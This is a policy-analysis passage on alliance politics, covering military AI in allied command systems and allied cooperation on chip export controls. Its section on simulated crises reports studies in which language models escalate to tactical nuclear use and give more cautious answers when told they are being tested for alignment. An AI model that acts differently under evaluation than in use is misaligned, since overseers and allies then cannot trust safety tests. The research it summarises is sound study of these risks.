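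American allies' own record in the Vietnam War is more relevant. The South Korean president, Park Chung-hee, sent more than 300,000 soldiers during the war, and about 5,000 of them died. Park feared that Washington would otherwise move American divisions from Korea to Vietnam, and he also won money and modern equipment in return. In 1971, while Korean soldiers were still fighting in Vietnam, President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea anyway. Australian ministers also saw sending troops as a way to keep the United States committed to their region, though they feared the spread of communism too and had encouraged Washington to fight. Britain refused to send troops, despite heavy American pressure and its need for American help with its currency, and its alliance with the United States survived.

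Allies made a similar range of choices over the Iraq War. Tony Blair wrote to President George W. Bush in July 2002 that he would be with him "whatever", and Britain sent some 46,000 personnel to the invasion. In 2016 the official British inquiry concluded that the relationship with Washington could bear honest disagreement and did not require unconditional support. Canada stayed out. South Korea and Japan sent troops after the invasion, partly because they wanted American help with North Korea. Jason Davidson's *America's Allies and War* (2011), which compares British, French and Italian decisions, attributes them to threat, prestige, domestic politics and the value each government placed on the alliance. Fear of losing American support was one motive among several, and it did not force any ally to join.

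Two other decisions from 2003 are closer to the choice Japan would face over Taiwan. Turkey's parliament failed to approve a plan to let about 62,000 American troops cross the country, which closed the northern route into Iraq. Relations with the United States suffered, but Turkey remained in NATO. Germany opposed the war and sent no forces, but it let the United States keep using its bases there. Both countries avoided most of the fighting and kept their alliance with the United States.

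Japan could not so easily do what Turkey and Germany did during the Iraq war. The United States was able to invade Iraq without the Turkish route, and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, even said publicly that it could manage without the British. But the United States might well lose Taiwan without Japanese bases, so a Japanese refusal would damage the alliance much more than Turkey's did. Letting American forces use those bases would also be more dangerous for Japan than it was for Germany, because Chinese missiles can reach every American base in Japan, while Iraq could not bomb the German airfields.

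## Does military AI make it harder for an ally to stay out?

Japan's right to refuse the use of its bases helps it stay out of a war only if Washington asks before the fighting starts and Japan is not already taking part in some other way. Military AI could make both conditions less likely to hold. Most of it is software that searches satellite images, combines reports from many sensors, and suggests which ship or aircraft should attack a target, rather than autonomous weapons. Such systems can leave less time to consult an ally, and can use data from the ally's radars in another country's attack. A rival's AI project could also itself become a reason for an attack.

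### Less time to ask

Allies have different interests and accept different risks, so they make joint decisions by bargaining. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, warned that AI could leave too little time for this. In one American exercise, a sensor in space detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it, so the network automatically sent another sensor for a closer look. AI then picked the best available platform to attack the ship, and a nearby destroyer received the targeting data. A similar system might one day warn several governments that a rival's mobile missile launchers were about to leave their bases. If the governments disagreed about attacking, they would have to reach a decision before the launchers dispersed.

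Faster software does not always mean less consultation, though. The time left to consult is roughly the time until the target moves, minus the time needed to find and identify it. The figures below are invented.

| Who uses AI | Minutes until the target moves | Minutes to find and identify it | Minutes left to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Only the patron | 60 | 5 | 55 |
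| Both sides | 15 | 5 | 10 |

If only the patron has AI, it has more than three times as long to consult. It may prefer to attack at once, but that would be its own choice. The patron has less time to consult when its rival speeds up too. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators in April that China's military was already using AI to increase its combat power, according to The Washington Times (2026).

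AI also creates decisions that nobody had to make before. If a launcher moves after 30 minutes and the patron needs 45 to find it, the patron cannot attack and has nothing to ask its ally. If AI cuts the search to five minutes, an attack becomes possible and the ally has 25 minutes to object. The ally may also face more targets than it can review. An official who needs ten minutes for each target can review six an hour, which is enough if staff officers propose four an hour but not if software proposes forty. With forty, the ally would have to agree to general rules beforehand, when it knew much less about the crisis.

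Lin-Greenberg also expected allies to differ in how much they trusted the software. In a 2018 survey, 25% of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 17% of South Koreans and 13% of Japanese. These figures are old and cover the public, not officers, but a Japanese minister may well want to check a recommendation that an American commander would accept. The minister might also need to check that a message is genuine, since a rival could fake a video of an American leader threatening to start a war. Lin-Greenberg thought allies could overcome these obstacles because they had coped with short deadlines before.

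### Taking part before deciding

Allied command systems have become much more closely connected since Lin-Greenberg wrote. On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications agency, NCIA, finalised its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American company, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Maven combines and analyses satellite images, intelligence and other data, and displays the results to commanders. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Maven let 20 to 50 soldiers do analysis that had once taken hundreds or thousands. US commands around the world already used it heavily. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that NATO went ahead with the deal during disputes with Washington over tariffs and Ukraine.

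In March 2026 a NATO vice admiral told Janes (2026) that Maven was going into all of the alliance's operational headquarters. Later reports say it reached initial operating capability, the stage at which a system is ready for its first real use, sometime in 2026. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 members now have access to it. But Arnel David, the US Army colonel who leads the rollout, complained that many officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint.

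Other projects connect sensors and weapons more directly. In February 2024, the Pentagon announced a first working version of its programme for this, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, where "combined" is the military term for operations with allies. NATO is building a "Kill Web" of sensors, drones and satellites along its eastern flank to find and strike a Russian attack before it gets moving, according to *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, NATO and the US Space Force launched a marketplace where the alliance can buy commercial space data faster (NATO, 2026).

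An ally could enter a war through such connections without deciding to, so it would have to act to stay out. Suppose it links a coastal radar to a shared network in peacetime, mainly to get better warning of attacks on itself. In a crisis, the patron's commander uses data from the radar to sink a rival's ship. The rival regards the radar as part of the weapon and bombs it. The ally's government must then decide whether to go to war after an attack on its own territory, although its parliament never voted on sinking the ship. It could have disconnected the radar when the crisis began, but it would have lost some of its own warning, and the patron might have seen this as desertion.

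The war in Ukraine suggests that the rival may not attack an ally for sharing intelligence. NATO members have given Ukraine intelligence that helped it attack Russian forces, and Russia has not gone to war with them. But attacking a NATO member could have brought the United States into the fighting, which gave Russia a strong reason to hold back. If the United States were already at war with China, bombing an ally's radar would carry much less additional risk for China.

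An ally may also lose control over how its partner uses its data. Lin-Greenberg notes that partners gave Turkey intelligence for the fight against Islamic State, and that Turkey may have used it to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. A patron could likewise use an ally's radar tracks for a purpose the ally did not agree to. This danger has grown as American and European policies on military AI have diverged. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow principles the allies had agreed on. Washington now puts speed first and rejects many regulatory limits. ICDS wants Europeans to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States.

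Staying disconnected can also strain an alliance. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons, so a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign, which caused resentment. Lin-Greenberg expects similar resentment between allies that have military AI and those that don't. A government that fears abandonment therefore has a reason to connect its systems, even though doing so increases its risk of entrapment.

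### Can an ally still refuse?

Military AI does not change an ally's legal right to stay out. NATO decides by consensus, and its treaty lets each member choose the action it considers necessary when another is attacked. Governments can also impose national caveats, which limit what their forces may do under allied command. In Afghanistan, some NATO members restricted where their troops could go and what fighting they could join.

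Germany has even applied such limits to a shared sensor system. NATO owns a fleet of AWACS radar aircraft with crews from several countries. In 2003 Germans helped fly them over Turkey during the Iraq War, which their government opposed. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2008 that parliament should have voted on the flights, because they could have drawn German soldiers into the fighting. When NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, Germany withdrew its crews from the aircraft over the Mediterranean and offered crews for Afghanistan instead. The operation continued, and Germany remained in NATO.

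A government that supplies a data feed has no crew to withdraw, but it could put caveats on the data. It might allow its radar tracks to be used to shoot down missiles but not to attack a rival's territory. Software could enforce that rule more consistently than a busy officer. The rule would be harder to apply once the system had merged the tracks with other countries' data, or if the patron controlled the settings.

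Shared systems might even help an ally object sooner. Before the Iraq War, allies had to judge American claims about Iraqi weapons largely from what Washington chose to show them. A government that saw the same reports as the patron's commanders could notice earlier that the patron was preparing to attack, or that the evidence was weak. The benefit depends on what the patron puts into the system. Lin-Greenberg observes that states usually share finished intelligence reports but often hold back the raw data because it reveals how they collected it.

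AI may also let a patron ask its allies for fewer soldiers. But Lin-Greenberg points out that weapons sparing a country's own soldiers also make it politically easier to start an operation. An ally might then contribute less to each of its patron's wars but face more of them, and the patron's drones may still need its airfields. Public opinion might keep South Korea or Germany from letting an ally use lethal autonomous weapons from its territory. In a survey Lin-Greenberg cites, 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed such weapons, compared with 52% of Americans.

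### What language models do in simulated crises

Maven includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and officers could come to rely on their advice. Advice that favoured escalation would make it harder for an ally to slow its patron down. Several researchers have therefore tested language models in simulated crises.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and separately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated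 the attack it had chosen.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This resembles Lin-Greenberg's concern about time, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. In one game, Claude's justification for escalating was that accepting a rival's gains would lead to a chain of losses around the world. Henry found that American officials had a similar worry during the 1954–55 Taiwan crisis, while most US allies wanted Washington to make the concession.

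Other experiments show less aggression. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds and then diverged, and they mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. Differences in game design probably explain some of the contrast with Payne's results, so neither study shows how aggressive AI is in general.

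The models' answers are also unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and actual use stayed below 2%. When each question was asked five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two allied headquarters could therefore give the same model the same facts and get opposite advice. This may be more likely if they work in different languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

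An ally could not simply rely on a safety test either. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 judgments. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began by telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. A model might therefore appear more cautious in a safety test than it would be in military use.

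*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) came closest to studying an alliance. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about control of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future returned escalation to near its usual level.

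These experiments measure how models respond to prompts, which is weak evidence about governments. Real leaders have advisers, voters and armed forces that may resist an order, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. Payne's games had only two players, and Jensen and colleagues did not offer consulting an ally as an option, so neither experiment can show whether commanders who use AI consult their allies less. The models Payne tested are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. The results still give an ally good reason to ask which model its patron's planners use, and how often the model's advice changes when they ask the same question again.

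### Attacks on AI projects

A patron might also start a conflict over AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expected countries to stop such a project by force if necessary, with cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computers and power supplies. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, no country should try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

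Critics think the analogy with nuclear deterrence fails. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which is hard to miss. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* emphasises, MAIM relies on sabotage before the dangerous AI exists, so a government would have to judge from incomplete evidence how close its rival was to building it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the rival's security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let other governments watch and sabotage the project. If security improved so much that cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

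Defenders of MAIM reply that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to watch a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on them. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* also argues that if a country let AI design its own successors with hardly any human oversight, even that country's allies would have reason for grave concern, because they too would suffer if the country lost control of the AI. An ally that shared this fear might welcome action against a Chinese project, in which case joining in would not be entrapment. It might also want to stop a similar project run by its own patron.

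American analysts have begun to openly discuss physical attacks on Chinese data centres. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that Washington rehearse a scenario in which China was close to AGI, to work out when and how it might intervene. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the recommendation, said at an online event in September that the options ranged from diplomacy to strikes on the data centres, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 (2026). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. Most of those Asian bases would be on allied soil. Stokes and Hu do not speak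 for their governments, which were preparing formal talks on AI safety at the time.

Something similar has already happened to Qatar, which hosts American forces. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites to set back a technology it feared. Iran responded by firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, although Qatar had played no part in the attack. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against American military targets (Vogt and Kollars 2026, *Data Center Warfare*). Secret sabotage would be less likely to provoke this kind of response. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment around 2010, and Iran did not respond with missile strikes on any country's bases.

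An ally could also become a target by hosting its patron's AI. This risk is limited for now because most AI compute is in the United States, so a rival that wanted to stop American companies from training a new model would mostly have to attack America itself. But limited grid capacity and political opposition are making it harder to build data centres there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and other countries are competing to host them. Vogt and Kollars expect the largest sites to become valuable military targets and new ones in the Indo-Pacific to change defence plans. A site in Australia or Japan that only ran existing models would be a poor target for a rival trying to prevent superintelligence, but a much better one if American commanders used those models to fight.

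## Do these fears explain cooperation on chip export controls?

Since 2018 the United States has pressed first the Netherlands, and later Japan and South Korea, to restrict China's access to advanced chips or the machines that make them. Each has cooperated up to a point. They may have cooperated because they feared the United States would abandon them, and limited their cooperation because they feared being drawn into its dispute with China. But American law, company profits and the allies' own views of China could also explain much of what they did.

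### The risks of refusing and of agreeing

An ally that refuses to restrict its exports may anger Washington and lose some protection or technology. An ally that agrees loses sales to China, one of its largest customers, and may suffer retaliation. Agreeing resembles entrapment, even though no soldiers are involved, because it draws the ally into a contest it did not start.

China has shown how it might retaliate. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published new export rules, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Chipmakers use both metals, and China produced almost all the world's gallium. In October 2025 China went further and announced that some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need licences,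 a rule plainly borrowed from American law. It suspended those rules the following month, after Trump and Xi met in Busan.

### How the foreign direct product rule changes the choice

China imitated the American foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese company may therefore need an American licence to sell a chip made in Taiwan to a customer in China. In 2020 Washington used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. A related rule covers foreign goods whose share of American parts exceeds a threshold, usually 25% for goods going to China. Washington can lower that threshold to zero for particular products.

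A company that ignores these rules risks fines and the loss of American parts, even with its own government's permission. ASML could hardly take that risk, because its machines depend on those parts.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule affects an ally's decision. Suppose the sales are worth 10 to the ally, and China would inflict further harm of 4 if the ally restricted them. Let F be the harm from angering Washington, through weaker protection or lost technology. If the ally refuses, assume an 80% chance that Washington uses the rule to block the sales anyway. By agreeing early, the ally might negotiate a narrower restriction that loses it only 6 in sales.

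| Situation | Cost of agreeing | Cost of refusing | The ally agrees if F is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No American rule | 14 | F | 14 |
| 80% chance that Washington applies the rule | 14 | 8 + F | 6 |
| The same chance, with a narrower deal on offer | 10 | 8 + F | 2 |

An ally that expects Washington to use the rule may agree even if it has little fear of losing its protection, so its agreement is poor evidence of that fear.

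The example assumes that China would not retaliate if Washington blocked the sales over the ally's objections. That assumption became less safe in April 2026, when China issued a decree against foreign laws that apply outside the country that passed them. China plans to list foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws, according to the Dutch trade minister's written answers to parliament, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). China could then punish ASML for obeying an American order, even if the Dutch government had opposed it. With that retaliation, refusing would cost the ally 11.2 + F in the example, and it would take the narrower deal even if F were zero. China presumably hopes the decree will instead lead companies to defy Washington.

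### What the Dutch agreed to

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, its most advanced type, to a Chinese chipmaker. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020), in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, described an extensive American campaign to stop the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. The Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019, and the machine did not ship. American parts reportedly made up less than 25% of the machine's value, so Washington could not easily have blocked the sale by law. Persuasion or political pressure explains the Dutch decision better than legal compulsion.

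The next request was harder to refuse. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, without waiting for its allies. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this a major gamble, since Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken the business American companies gave up. ASML already felt it had given enough. In December its chief executive, Peter Wennink, complained that the ban on EUV sales had helped American companies selling other equipment, and that some of them earned 25% or more of their revenue in China, compared with ASML's 15%.

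According to PRIO's *Towards a Chip-Alliance?*, news agencies reported on 27 January 2023 that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join the US chip export controls. Paul van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, argued in *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* (van Gerven, 2023) that the Dutch had little choice because Washington could have imposed powerful measures of its own.

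The Dutch government gave different reasons. On 8 March the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that it would control exports of the most advanced immersion DUV machines, which are a generation older than EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips. Her letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), gave three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, but Russia is a member and could block any proposal. The letter mentioned talks with "international partners" but did not name China or the United States.

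China still objected, and its ambassador warned the Dutch in a newspaper interview. Schreinemacher (2023) replied in a second *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* that the controls were neutral between countries and that trade with China, worth €73 billion in 2021, remained important.

The Dutch tightened their rules twice more. In October 2023 Washington cut the American-content threshold to zero for two older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories, which put those sales under American control. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the same machines, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. This returned some authority to the Dutch without greatly changing what China could buy. In January 2025 the Dutch added some measuring and inspection tools to their controls. That month the prime minister,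 Dick Schoof, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He also said the two countries were aligned on China.

The Dutch have not given Washington everything it asked for. In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging them to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines already sold to China, according to Fortune (2024). Two years later, members of Congress were still trying to stop that servicing.

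The early controls cost ASML less than Wennink had feared. Chinese customers bought large numbers of the machines that the rules still allowed, and China's share of the company's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. The share was 33% in 2025, and ASML expected about 20% in 2026, according to a question in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a record of parliamentary questions and answers. Satisfying Washington was much easier because it meant giving up only the most advanced machines.

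### Nexperia

A dispute over much simpler chips hurt the Dutch more. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes basic chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 29 September 2025, Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. This included Nexperia because its parent, Wingtech, was on the list. The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, and a court soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Within weeks, carmakers around the world ran short of chips (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

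Dutch ministers said they had acted on their own because Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that replacing him might help the company get an exemption from the blacklist. Both accounts could be true, since the ministers could have had a sound reason to intervene and still have chosen when to do it because of American pressure.

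The dispute eased only after Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of October. Washington suspended its ownership rule, China began to allow exports again, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. The quarrel inside the company continued, and in February 2026 a Dutch court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept the chief executive suspended. The order of events was discouraging for a government worried about entrapment, because the Netherlands took a step that suited Washington and suffered the retaliation, and then the United States and China settled part of the matter without it. Lawfare concludes instead that the United States and its allies should answer Chinese economic coercion together and pay as much attention to basic chips as to advanced ones.

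### Japan's list of 23

Japan moved more slowly than the Netherlands at first. On 13 March 2023, five days after the Dutch announcement, Tech Wire Asia (2023) reported that Japan's trade minister had still not decided on any restrictions. On 31 March the government announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for lithography and for cleaning, coating and etching wafers. The rules took effect in July and required individual licences for exports to all but 42 friendly countries and territories. The minister said the rules were not aimed at any particular country, but China was not among the 42.

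Japan risked losing sales to China, which in early 2024 provided close to half the revenue of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest chip-equipment company. Like ASML, Tokyo Electron was still selling China many less advanced machines. But when Washington asked for tighter controls that year, Chinese officials reportedly threatened severe economic retaliation, and Toyota privately warned the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals needed for cars. China later restricted rare earths after Takaichi's remark about Taiwan, which showed that it could carry out such a threat, though that dispute was not about chips.

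Japan's own view of China explains much of its decision. Its national security strategy of December 2022, published before the chip agreement, called China its greatest strategic challenge. A government that believed this had reason to restrict machines useful to the Chinese military even if Washington had not asked. It also had reason to wait for the Dutch, because Japan's Nikon makes DUV machines that compete with ASML's, and each government could worry that the other's company would take any sales its own gave up.

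Neither country copied the American controls in full. For example, according to War on the Rocks, they did not stop their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories. This may not have been a deliberate refusal, since a government may lack a legal power that Washington wants it to use, although it could ask its parliament for one. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines the gaps between American and allied law, including controls on services and on particular users.

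### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea cooperated less than the Netherlands, although it probably relies more directly on American protection because it faces a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons. If fear of abandonment decided policy, we would expect South Korea to have cooperated at least as much. According to HCSS, a Dutch think tank, South Korea held back in September 2022 from the "Chip 4", an American plan to coordinate with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because it feared Chinese retaliation. China had punished South Korea in 2016 and 2017 for hosting an American missile-defence system by forcing the Korean company Lotte to close most of its shops in China and stopping group tours to Korea.

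South Korea also had unusually large investments in China. Samsung and SK Hynix ran memory-chip factories there that needed American equipment, and China provided an estimated 25% of Samsung's chip revenue and 40% of SK Hynix's. In 2022, China received more than half of South Korea's chip shipments, according to China-US Focus.

Washington's October 2022 rules could have cut those factories off from equipment, but the US government gave both companies a one-year waiver and made it open-ended in 2023. While the waiver lasted, Seoul did not have to choose. It also avoided choosing when Washington reportedly asked it to keep Korean companies from taking over the sales Micron lost to a ban in China. A Korean vice minister said the companies would decide for themselves.

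On 29 August 2025, four days after President Lee Jae-myung visited the White House, the US Commerce Department said it would end the waiver by withdrawing the companies' special status at the end of the year. Earlier that summer, South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. In December Washington approved equipment shipments for 2026 only, so the companies would have to apply again for the following year. The factories kept running, but Washington could now ask for something in return each time the companies applied.

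In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar controls, but not South Korea. The same package restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea. An ally that held back from adopting controls could therefore avoid Chinese retaliation for a while, but it lost some control over its own exports.

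### American chips for China

While the United States was asking its allies to give up sales to China, it repeatedly changed its policy on Nvidia's. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25%.

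To an ally, this looked as if Washington treated sales to China as a danger when Dutch companies made them and as income when American companies did. Christophe Fouquet, who succeeded Wennink at ASML, had already said in 2024 that the American campaign seemed increasingly motivated by economics. But Washington's position is more consistent than it looks, because a chip sold to China becomes outdated within a few years, while a machine can help China make its own chips for a decade or more. A government could sensibly allow chip sales and block machine sales, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. That policy also protects Nvidia's market at ASML's expense.

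Some allied companies stood to gain from the reversal. Nvidia's chips contain Korean memory, so Chinese orders would benefit SK Hynix and Samsung. But the orders proved unreliable because China discouraged its companies from buying the chips. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no Chinese revenue, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

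### The MATCH Act

Congress has been trying to make the controls tighter and harder to reverse. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would use the foreign direct product rule to force allies to comply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to China, name five Chinese chip companies for special restrictions, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) justifies this partly by AI's effect on the military balance.

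The bill's sponsors also argue on commercial grounds that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Wennink made nearly the same complaint about American competitors in 2022. Both complaints can be right because the rules cover different machines and change often.

According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in May 2026 that the Netherlands shared its partners' security concerns but opposed the bill's reach into other countries. He argued that each country should decide its own export controls. He did not mention Nvidia's sales in his answers.

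In June Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby against the bill and, on the same trip, signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, the American-led effort on supply chains. Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped a reputation as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing controls were enough. Cooperation used as a bargaining tool is hard to distinguish from cooperation out of fear. The Dutch had attended the launch of Pax Silica the previous December but waited to join until the European Commission did, which suggests that they were not especially eager to please the United States.

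Their language has since hardened. In November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", while the cabinet prepared for the bill to pass, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). If it passes, the Dutch plan to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by Chinese state media in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill might undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (*Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, The Hague Insider, 2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over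 long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily, 2026).

The protests have won a concession on servicing. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the rules so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two bills would stop Nvidia from selling its more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package by 5 December.

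ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an administration can now change most chip controls at will, whereas the bill would fix them in law. An ally that mainly worried about another reversal like the one over the H200 might welcome the bill, but it would also find it harder to win exceptions by talking to the White House.

### Testing the explanations

Allies should have tightened their chip export controls when American protection looked doubtful if fear of abandonment drove their cooperation, or after Washington changed its rules if they were responding to American law.

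| What Washington did | What the ally did next |
|---|---|
| Lobbied against the EUV sale, 2018–19 | The Netherlands let the licence lapse, 2019 |
| Restricted its own companies, October 2022 | The Netherlands and Japan announced controls, March 2023 |
| Claimed authority over two older ASML machines, October 2023 | The Netherlands required its own licences for them, September 2024 |
| Extended the foreign direct product rule but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, December 2024 | The Netherlands added measuring and inspection tools, January 2025 |
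| Ended the open-ended Korean waiver, August 2025 | The Korean companies obtained annual approval, December 2025 |
| Considered forcing allies to match its controls, 2026 | The Netherlands lobbied against the bill with its European partners |

The timing suggests that American law explains cooperation better than fear of abandonment does. The main agreement came in early 2023, when the United States was arming Ukraine and President Biden had repeatedly said that American forces would defend Taiwan. Few allies then had a new reason to expect abandonment. They had a strong reason after the Greenland dispute of January 2026, yet the Dutch spent the rest of that year arguing against tighter controls.

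Timing alone cannot show whether these fears explain cooperation, because allies were also learning about China's chipmaking ability. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many experts had expected, and the chip's manufacturer had used ASML's DUV machines. This might have led the Dutch to tighten their rules in 2024 regardless of what Washington did.

Official statements are limited evidence of why the Dutch cooperated. Schreinemacher's letter reads as if the decision rested entirely on Dutch security grounds. But a minister acting under American pressure would also have had reason to write that letter, to avoid looking weak and to give China less cause to retaliate. Schoof's comments are more useful because he admitted the pressure. They suggest that the Dutch agreed with Washington about the danger but would have restricted exports less without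 it.

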